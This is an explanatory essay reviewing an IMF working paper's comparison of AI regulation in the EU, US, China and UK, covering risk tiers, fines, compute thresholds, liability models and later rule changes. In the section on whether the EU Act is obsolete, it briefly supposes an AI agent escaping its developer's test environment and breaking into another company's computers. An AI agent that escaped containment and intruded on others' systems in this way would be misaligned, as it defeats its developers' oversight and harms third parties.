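# Comunale and Manera's survey of AI regulation in the EU, the US, China and elsewhere

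## What the survey compares and how

*The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* (2024) is a survey by Mariarosaria Comunale and Andrea Manera, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). One half reviews research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, productivity and growth. The other half compares how governments regulate AI, mainly in the European Union, the United States and China, with shorter passages on the UK, Japan, Brazil and India.

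The IMF published the survey in March 2024 as a working paper, a format it uses to share research in progress and invite comments. The views are Comunale and Manera's own, not those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so citing the paper as IMF policy would be a mistake.

The survey covers information up to 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. It therefore describes a version of the Act that still needed language corrections and the formal consent of the member governments. In July 2024 Comunale and Manera published a short update with the same findings through SUERF, a European association of central bankers, regulators and academics. The update extended the sources to mid-May and replaced the provisional Act with the published law, Regulation 2024/1689, which took effect on 1 August 2024.

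Theory suggests that AI will affect most occupations and change economic growth, but the evidence so far is inconclusive about its effects on employment and productivity. Regulators have mostly worked on issues that economists have not studied, such as bias, privacy and safety. National rules differ widely in what they cover and how they work. Comunale and Manera attribute these differences to a hard trade-off between safety and the wish for a domestic AI industry, and recommend closer international cooperation in response.

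### Speed, scope and approach

The comparison takes its framework from Tom Wheeler's 2023 Brookings essay, *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Writing about the US Congress, Wheeler argued that AI develops too quickly for industrial-era statutes to keep up, that AI in a video game should not face the same rules as AI in a power grid, and that someone has to decide who regulates and how. He proposed a new federal agency that could turn codes of conduct into enforceable rules, with industry, civil society and government drafting the codes together.

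Comunale and Manera shorten these challenges to speed, scope and approach, and use them to compare countries. On speed, Japan and the UK prefer guidelines that they can revise quickly, while the EU prefers firm rules against risks that might appear quickly. Scope covers how a country defines AI and which areas its rules apply to. Approach is the mechanism a country uses to regulate. This shorter list reduces Wheeler's question of who regulates to a contrast between a centralised EU and a decentralised US, and the survey's main table has no column for enforcement.

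Three basic approaches recur in the survey. Ex-ante risk assessment means classifying and checking an AI system by its possible harm before anyone releases or uses it. Ex-post liability holds a developer or provider responsible for harm after it has happened. Under a guideline-based approach, a government publishes principles and its agencies give guidance, mostly without imposing new binding duties on companies.

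In practice, regimes mix ex-ante and ex-post rules. According to the survey, Brazil's draft law requires developers to assess risks before launch and also holds them liable for damage afterwards. A label such as "ex-ante" therefore describes only the main part of a regime.

### Six reasons and three documents

The survey also sorts rules by their purpose. Comunale and Manera find six main reasons for regulating AI, counting privacy and copyright separately although they discuss both under one heading:

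- Competition: a few firms hold much of the data and the chips, and sellers can use AI to work out the most that each customer will pay.
- Privacy: a model can leak personal data from its training, or infer facts about people who never disclosed them.
- Copyright: the dispute concerns both the works that developers use for training and the ownership of what a model produces.
- National security: the worries here are mainly cyberattacks and weapons.
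- Ethics and bias: one widely used healthcare algorithm took expected cost as a stand-in for medical need, and black patients received less care as a result.
- Financial stability: algorithms at different firms might settle on the same strategy and amplify a market swing.

Effects on elections come under "other issues" and get no column in the table.

Three documents make up the core of the comparison. The AI Act is the EU's. For the US, the survey takes President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 US order). For China it takes the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), in force since August 2023. Two technical terms matter for coverage. A general-purpose AI model, in the EU Act, is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products.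 A dual-use foundation model, in the US order, is a large and broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Put into words from the survey's text and appendix, the comparison looks like this:

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | AI Act, text of 13 March 2024 | 2023 US order | Interim Measures |
| Approach | Ex-ante risk assessment | Decentralised guidelines, principles and priorities | Ethical design and content rules, ex-post liability |
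| Coverage | AI applications and general-purpose AI models | AI and AI models, including dual-use foundation models | Generative AI services for the public |
| Competition | Reference to existing EU competition law | Measures to promote competition and address concentration in key inputs | No use of data, algorithms or platforms for monopoly |
| Privacy | Builds on existing data protection law | Privacy-preserving techniques, compliance with existing law | Provider duties to protect users' inputs and records |
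| Copyright | Compliance duty for providers of general-purpose AI models | Request for recommendations from the Copyright Office | General protection of intellectual property, no direct copyright provision |
| National security | Exclusively military and security systems exempt | Reporting duties for developers of dual-use foundation models | Ban on content that endangers national security |
| Ethics and bias | Strict duties in areas such as hiring and education | Guidance against algorithmic bias | Duty to prevent discrimination in data and design |
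| Financial stability | Role for existing financial supervisors | Cybersecurity best practices for financial firms | No specific provision |

The EU, the US and China differ most on national security. The EU exempts exclusively military and security uses, a field that belongs to its member states, while the US and China both treat security as a reason to act. All three cover financial stability only lightly, and Comunale and Manera suspect this is because independent authorities such as central banks usually handle it. The survey's table separately marks areas that existing law already covers, which are not gaps. For example, EU competition law applies to AI companies as it does to any other company.

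### What counts as AI

These rules apply only to programs that meet their definitions of AI. The survey's appendix collects those definitions, which differ from one another.

The EU Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The US order uses an earlier statute's wording to define AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The UK government's 2023 white paper does not fully define AI but names two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. China's Interim Measures do not define AI. They apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public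 in mainland China, so a company that uses the same model only in-house is not covered. An April 2023 draft also covered research and development.

In 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams, UK regulators used an algorithm to produce grades. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how it combined teachers' assessments with historical data, using statistical methods that were decades old. Students and parents complained that it was opaque and unreliable, and senior civil servants resigned. Whether a law on AI would cover such an algorithm depends on how the law defines AI.

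The grading formula would probably count as AI under the US wording, because it pursued a goal that humans had set and its predictions changed real lives. It would not count under the Interim Measures, because a grade is not the kind of generated content they cover. The British white paper also suggests that it would not count, even though the problem arose in Britain. The paper associates adaptivity with finding patterns that people cannot easily discern, and a conventional statistical formula does not fit that description well.

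Whether a similar grading program in an EU country would count as an AI system is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require a capacity to infer, but exclude some programs that infer only in a narrow way, such as a forecast that always predicts the historical average, or regression (fitting a formula to past data) used to speed up established optimisation methods. The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could match, and this exclusion might well cover the grading program.

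The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to this reasoning in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), written in February, when the Commission first published the guidelines. The July version keeps the disputed passages. ICCL reads the exemption for regression as covering only optimisation, so the Act would still apply to regression that helps decide who receives public benefits. It also found it bizarre that long use of a method should count as a sign that the method is not AI. ICCL seems to have the better argument on the text of the Act, since the relevant recital's test is whether a system learns, reasons or models, with no exception for old methods. However, the same recital excludes "simpler traditional software systems", which gives the Commission some support. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make any final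 ruling.

Whether this program is an AI system matters a great deal because the Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use. If it is one, its provider must meet requirements for testing, documentation, human oversight and registration; otherwise the Act imposes no duties. The question matters much less for most software, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act.

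A broad definition can also cause problems. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2017, and a city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. The group spent much of its eighteen months on the definition. O'Shaughnessy still recommends starting broad, with legislators writing a general definition and agencies adding precise ones for particular problems. That has since become harder in the US. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) concludes that Congress now has to get the definitions right in the legislation itself. Vague wording is riskier now, but that conclusion is slightly too strong, since Congress can still expressly delegate the task to agencies.

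The US definition also has a possible gap that the survey does not discuss. It lists predictions, recommendations and decisions, but not content. O'Shaughnessy notes that the older international definition, which has the same list, arguably leaves out systems that generate text or images. The 2023 US order avoids this problem for the largest models by defining dual-use foundation models separately.

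### How far to trust the comparison

The table lists the three documents in one row without showing that they differ in legal force, so they look more alike than they are. The EU Act is legislation backed by fines. The US order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The Interim Measures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators, according to the US Library of Congress in *China* (2023).

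Comunale and Manera say that they leave out US state laws and the national laws of EU members. The omission matters more for the US. *Governing the AI Transition* (Wheeler, 2026) reports about 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures by February 2026, compared with some 300 in Congress. Most bills never become law, and the count comes two years after the survey, but a table limited to federal action will show the US relying on guidelines whatever the states enact. In the EU, the Act applies directly in every member state, so national law adds less. The exception is national security, where the survey calls the EU "ambiguous". Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also appears in the text but not in the table.

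The survey relies on an unofficial English translation by China Law Translate for China, because the official text exists only in Chinese. The copy in the document archive AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, carries a warning to that effect. The risk of relying on a translation is modest for a comparison at this level of detail. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a separate unofficial translation, also lists national security among the aims in Article 1, which fits the survey's account.

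Appendix B, which supplies much of the detail on general law, deserves more caution. According to footnotes, the authors structured its EU, US and UK parts "with the help of gen-AI tools", but how much the tools contributed is unclear. Some entries are very brief (US privacy law gets a single sentence), and at least one is wrong. The Chinese part, which has no footnote about AI tools, describes the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law as proposals. Both were already in force, and Article 1 of the Interim Measures cites them as part of the Measures' legal basis.

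The survey's clearest inconsistency is about copyright. In their discussion of reasons, Comunale and Manera write that among the new rules only the US order mentions copyright explicitly. Ten pages later they list two duties for providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU Act, which are to comply with the EU's Copyright Directive and to publish a summary of the content used for training. The appendix repeats the first duty. The survey's cut-off date doesn't explain the inconsistency, since both duties were in the text of 13 March. If anything, the EU Act goes further on copyright than the US order, which only calls for recommendations from the Copyright Office. Part of the confusion comes from mixing the question of what goes into a model, which the EU duties address, with the question of who owns its output. On ownership, Comunale and Manera consistently say that the new rules leave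 the matter open and that courts in the US and China decide case by case.

The survey is also inconsistent about national security, though this is a smaller problem. The introduction singles out the US for covering it explicitly, but a later section calls it a key objective of the Chinese rules.

The scheme is still useful, because most of the errors are in single cells that anyone with the legal texts can correct without changing the rest. It separates what a government regulates from how it does so, a distinction that talk of "strict" and "lax" countries tends to blur. The EU and China both prohibit the use of AI to manipulate people, and both require steps against bias. But an EU provider of a high-risk system has to show that it meets the requirements before release, while a Chinese provider is responsible for the content its service produces. China's rules look more intrusive on content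 but cover far fewer kinds of software. For example, a program that screens job applicants without generating anything for the public is on the EU's high-risk list but outside the Interim Measures.

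## Checking risk before release: the EU AI Act

A company that wants to sell software for screening job applicants in the EU first has to work out which of the AI Act's four risk tiers the product belongs to. The tier depends mostly on the software's intended purpose, which the provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market) states in its instructions and sales material. The Act, in the text that the Council of the EU published in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators judged this in advance by listing uses, so nobody calculates it for each product. An employer that uses the software is a deployer, the Act's term for a professional user.

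Comunale and Manera describe the tiers roughly as follows:

| Tier | Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Clear threat to safety, livelihoods or fundamental rights, contrary to EU values | Social scoring | Ban |
| High | Listed use with a high risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Screening job applicants | Requirements and checks before release, registration |
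| Specific transparency | Interaction with people that carries a risk of manipulation | Chatbot | Duty to make users aware that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Everything else | Spam filter | No additional requirements |

Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data in a few listed situations, such as a search for a missing person, if a court or an administrative authority has approved it.

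The survey lists eight areas in the high-risk tier: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment. A provider in one of the eight areas can avoid the high-risk tier if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, documents its reasoning before release, and registers the system. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but one that scores the applicants would not, because the Act always treats profiling of people in these areas as high-risk.

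### The steps for a high-risk system

Before release, the provider of the screening software has to:

1. set up a risk management system that identifies and evaluates possible harms, for example that the program marks down women because most past hires were men;
2. train it on data that meet quality standards, such as being representative;
3. test it during development and again before it goes on the market;
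4. keep technical documentation and records;
5. tell deployers about its characteristics, limits and accuracy;
6. design it so that people can supervise it, and make it adequately accurate, robust and secure;
7. complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets these requirements;
8. register itself and the system in an EU database.

For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the eight areas, only biometric systems currently require outside assessors, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. So the company selling the screening software certifies its own product, and a regulator may not look at the file until something goes wrong. The survey's label for the EU's approach, "ex-ante risk assessment", is accurate about the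 timing but suggests more outside scrutiny than most providers will face.

### General-purpose models

The tiers classify AI systems by their use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act regulates it separately. Comunale and Manera mix the two categories when they write of general-purpose AI that is "high risk" or systemic. The Act applies "high risk" to systems and "systemic risk" to models. A screening program built on a very large model involves both.

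Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested the models, give information to companies that build on them, and meet the two copyright-related duties. If a model has a free and open licence and doesn't pose systemic risk, its provider has to meet only the copyright-related duties.

The survey describes systemic risk loosely, as a possible impact on the EU's internal market or on fundamental rights. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, is narrower in one respect, because the risk must be specific to models with high-impact capabilities. The survey also omits the computing threshold that matters most in practice for deciding which models qualify. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point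 operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations.

This is a presumption, and both providers and the Commission can depart from it. A provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out. Companies plan their computing long before training ends, so they can often give notice early. A provider can then contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

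Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The survey lists those duties but omits the duty to evaluate the models, which is the closest the Act comes to a safety check on the models themselves. The Act's wording, given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, includes adversarial testing in this duty, where testers try to make the model misbehave. Even so, a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

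### Who enforces the Act, and what a breach costs

The AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluates general-purpose models and investigates possible infringements. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and only coordinates and advises. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so the survey's description of the EU as centralised fits the oversight of general-purpose models better than the oversight of AI systems.

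The EU has since centralised more of its enforcement. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for most systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. It therefore usually oversees a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority still oversees a small firm's screening software built on another company's model.

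Comunale and Manera correctly give the highest fine, for a banned practice, as up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which matches SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*. They attach the middle fine, €15 million or 3%, to a failure to notify unacceptable applications, but it covers breaches of most ordinary duties, including those of providers, importers, distributors and deployers. This is the survey's most misleading error about the Act, since a reader would conclude that the fine for skipping a conformity assessment is small. The survey gives the fine for false information to the authorities as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover, but the percentage in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* is 1%. The survey's figure probably comes from the political agreement of December 2023.

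The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts, but for smaller firms it is the lower. The survey omits the separate fine for providers of general-purpose models, which can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

None of this money goes to the people harmed. A provider can owe a large fine without having hurt anyone, or owe none after causing serious damage if it followed every rule.

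### Prior checks or liability

In *The Risks of Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2023), Martin Kretschmer and colleagues prefer holding companies liable for the harm they cause to checking risk before release. As Comunale and Manera summarise the argument, liability encourages better data and safer products while leaving developers free to innovate, whereas prior checks put the burden on developers alone and favour large firms, which can afford the legal costs. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and the companies that offer services based on their technology, depending on where the harm originated.

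The claim about developers doesn't fit the final Act, which also imposes duties and fines on deployers. The worry about cost is better supported. The Omnibus states that compliance has been a heavier burden than legislators expected, and it allows smaller firms simplified documentation. This is evidence that costs are high, but not that large firms have gained from them.

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reach a more conditional result in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, which the survey also summarises, developers choose how novel an algorithm to release. More novel algorithms bring more benefit, but their damage is harder to predict. Developers bear only part of that damage, so they release algorithms that are too novel.

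In an invented example, a developer can release one of three versions of a program that prioritises hospital patients. Each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the more novel ones do more damage when they fail. The figures are in millions of euros, and for simplicity the developer receives the whole gain.

| Version | Gain | Damage if it fails | Expected damage | Net value to society | Developer's payoff if it bears a quarter of the damage |
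|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 80 | 8 | 32 | 38 |
| Moderate | 60 | 200 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| Radical | 90 | 800 | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The developer releases the radical version, although the moderate one is worth 30 more to society. If a regulator forbids anything more novel than the moderate version, the developer chooses that version, which earns it 55, while the cautious one would earn it only 38. The limit doesn't change how the damage is divided, so other people still bear 15 of the expected 20. The regulator also has to set the limit correctly. If it allows only the cautious version, society gets 8 less than it would from the moderate one, and if it allows the radical version, the limit has no effect.

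Under full liability, the developer's payoffs become 32, 40 and 10, the same as society's, so it picks the moderate version without anyone setting a limit, and the victims receive compensation. With only three versions to choose from, making the developer bear more than half the liability would be enough. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, only full liability works, because a developer who can choose any degree of novelty will still choose slightly too much if it avoids paying part of the damages.

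Their answer changes when developers can first test an algorithm on part of the population. The best policy is then to require this testing at every level of novelty and to add limited liability for harm after full release. Approving algorithms based on the test alone works less well, because developers then test ones that are too novel. By contrast, the AI Act permits trials in real-world conditions but doesn't generally require them, and its conformity assessments check a system against a list of requirements rather than measuring the harm it does to a sample of users.

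Liability has a serious weakness when the developer cannot pay in full. If the hospital developer can pay at most 100, a failure of the radical version under full liability costs it 100 instead of 800, so its expected cost is only 10. Its payoffs are now 32, 50 and 80, and it chooses the radical version again. The release limit would still stop it from doing so. Compulsory insurance could partly fix the weakness in liability, but only if insurers can price a rare disaster and have the money to cover it.

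Damages also cannot reverse some harms, such as a patient's death, and a court may take years to award compensation. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), another model in the survey, society learns how dangerous a technology is as adoption spreads, so it can make sense to keep the technology out of sectors where it could do the most harm until the risks are clearer.

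The strength of these arguments depends heavily on the product. Software that screens job applicants usually does limited harm, and the employer can probably pay for it, so Kretschmer and colleagues have a fairly good case there, although a rejected applicant may never find out that a program was at fault. Liability alone looks inadequate for a model that could help cause a disaster whose damage exceeds its developer's assets.

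The EU has kept the checks before release but dropped some of its proposed liability rules. When Comunale and Manera wrote, it was still considering an AI liability directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

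The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did become law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. They still have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, though courts can presume some of this when the technology is very complex. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination on its own. A patient injured by the hospital program could claim under it, but a job applicant unfairly rejected by the screening software would have to rely on other laws.

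### Has the Act become obsolete?

Comunale and Manera warned that AI rules might be obsolete by the time they applied, unless their definitions and coverage were flexible. They expected the Act to apply in full within two to three years, but it has taken longer. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the eight listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

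The high-risk duties were delayed mostly for administrative reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. No provider has yet had to meet these duties, so they can hardly be obsolete. But the delay has a lasting drawback. A provider that first sells a type of system before the duties start can keep selling new copies without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Screening software released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many products, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

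The Act has some of the flexibility that the survey asked for. The Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and it can change the computing threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says the initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. It was still 10^25 in July 2026. Cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities below it, so it will become a worse guide unless the Commission updates it. The Commission can reduce this problem by designating individual models.

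The EU has also amended the Act to address a new harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but according to the law firm CMS, the Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026. It can fine a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

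Harm before release would be a harder case. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) might get out of its developer's test environment and break into another company's computers.

The Act might not cover such a test. The Council of the EU text excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to this exclusion, but an agent's unplanned escape from a closed test doesn't easily fit that exception. The developer would have a weaker argument for the exclusion if the model was already on the market. The duty to assess systemic risk also expressly covers risks from development. If the exclusion did apply, the incident would support the survey's warning, because most of the Act's duties begin at release, after the damage would have occurred.

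## Guidelines and provider responsibility: the US, the UK and China

The EU Act imposes duties directly on companies, whereas President Biden's order of October 2023 mostly assigned federal departments and agencies tasks, many with deadlines. For instance, the Commerce Department had to write guidelines for marking AI-generated content, and the Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers. The archive AGORA classifies the order as applying primarily to government. The order also set out eight principles and priorities, including safety, competition, civil rights and support for workers.

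### The 2023 US order and its replacement

The order's main binding rule for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to report their training activities, their protections against model theft, and the results of safety tests, but the order gave the government no power to block a release. Section 4.2 set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A general model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed high-impact in the EU but would not have to be reported in the US.

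A panel of fellows at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, assessed the order shortly after Biden signed it. According to Comunale and Manera, the panel praised the order's breadth, but many members pointed out that nobody could enforce the resulting standards and guidelines without further legislation. Several thought the reporting duty was the most consequential part. The warning about enforcement proved correct. Congress passed no such legislation while the order was in force, and the reporting duty ended when the order did.

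President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later, a new order required White House advisers to draw up an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The plan, released in July 2025, called for removing rules that slow AI development but kept some safety testing. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

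The document behind the US row of the survey's table lasted only ten months after the survey came out, while the EU and Chinese documents are still in force. The table leaves out legal force, so readers could not have anticipated this difference from it. The label "decentralised" has remained more accurate than the entries in the US row, because much of the binding US regulation now comes from the states.

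### State laws and older federal powers

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for draft legislation that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, which generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

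Several state laws took effect on 1 January 2026:

- California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Penalties go up to $1 million, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.
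- Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and they have to tell people when they use it.
- Texas bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building AI in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, the closest in the US to the EU's approach, but postponed it before it applied. California's law uses the same computing threshold as the revoked federal order and restores a narrower version of its reporting duty by statute.

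Federal agencies can also act under laws that predate AI. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it pursue a company that misled customers about safety but doesn't require anyone to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The survey's marks for general law cannot show how often agencies use such powers.

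### The UK's principles

The UK government's white paper of March 2023 gives existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles are not law, and they apply to uses of AI rather than particular technologies. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar program that helps diagnose patients. The EU's tiers rest on much the same idea, but a UK company has no new list of requirements to meet, only the laws that its regulators already enforce.

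This works less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use and so no obvious regulator. In February 2024 the government accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules. The Labour government elected that July promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, though people can still contest such decisions and ask for a human to step in.

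The AI Security Institute partly fills the gap. It began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. It tests advanced models, some before release, by agreement with their developers. The government gave it no legal power to demand access or stop a release, so the survey's description of the UK as relying on guidelines and voluntary measures was still accurate at the end of 2025. Unlike the US order, British guidance has survived a change of government, probably in part because UK regulators apply it through statutes, such as data protection and equality law, that a new prime minister cannot revoke.

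### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures are binding and place most duties on providers, meaning anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. According to the English copy at AGORA, providers training models must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve data quality. They must also take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose data and run the service.

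The content rules are the most distinctive part of China's approach. A service must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false and harmful information. Providers bear responsibility as producers of online content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, report them and keep the records.

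Providers must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means that the services could influence what many people think or do.

The penalties mostly come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

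The final text is much milder than the April 2023 draft. DigiChina, a translation and research project at Stanford University, published the draft in English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Matter | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
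| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and diversity | Effective measures to improve them |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction of the model, no fixed deadline |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) | None |

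The change to the accuracy rule probably mattered most. Language models sometimes state falsehoods, and no developer knows how to prevent this completely, so every public chatbot would have broken the draft rule.

Comunale and Manera also write that the final version narrowed the scope from all uses of generative AI to public ones. DigiChina's translation of the draft supports this, but the original Chinese is ambiguous. It can also mean developing or using generative AI to serve the public, in which case the draft never covered purely internal use. The final version expressly exempts such use.

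### China's other AI rules

Comunale and Manera write in their introduction that China has focused on "algorithm recommendation and ethical reviews", but they analyse only the Interim Measures. The phrase better fits an earlier set of rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), which DigiChina translated into English. These rules cover algorithms that choose, rank or generate information for users of online services, such as the feed in a video app. Providers must explain in general terms how the algorithm works and let users turn off personalised recommendations. They may not design it to cause addiction or use it to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms must protect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns jobs. Providers of services that could influence opinion must file details of the algorithm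 within ten working days of launch.

The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, apply to generated or altered text, sound, images and video. According to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must verify users' real identities, review their inputs and the system's output, and add a technical mark to the output. They must also add a conspicuous label where the output could mislead the public, for example when it shows a swapped face or imitates a voice. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing. Since these rules already covered most generative AI, the Interim Measures added less than the survey's table suggests.

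China's new labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Providers must now put a hidden mark in a file's metadata as well as a visible label on most content, and platforms must check for the hidden mark when users upload files. Mills reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sanctioned apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement partly to labelling.

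China introduced two more sets of rules in 2026. Measures from March require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, with outside experts for some high-risk activities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July. These apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not to customer service bots or productivity tools, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*.

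### Is China's approach "ex-post liability"?

The survey's label for China omits the checks before release, even though Comunale and Manera list security assessments in their text.

For the assessments, the April draft referred to a 2018 regulation, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Under that regulation, a company can assess itself but must submit its report before a new service goes online. Officials then review the report and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. Algorithm filing looks more like simple registration, because the 2022 rules let companies file after launch.

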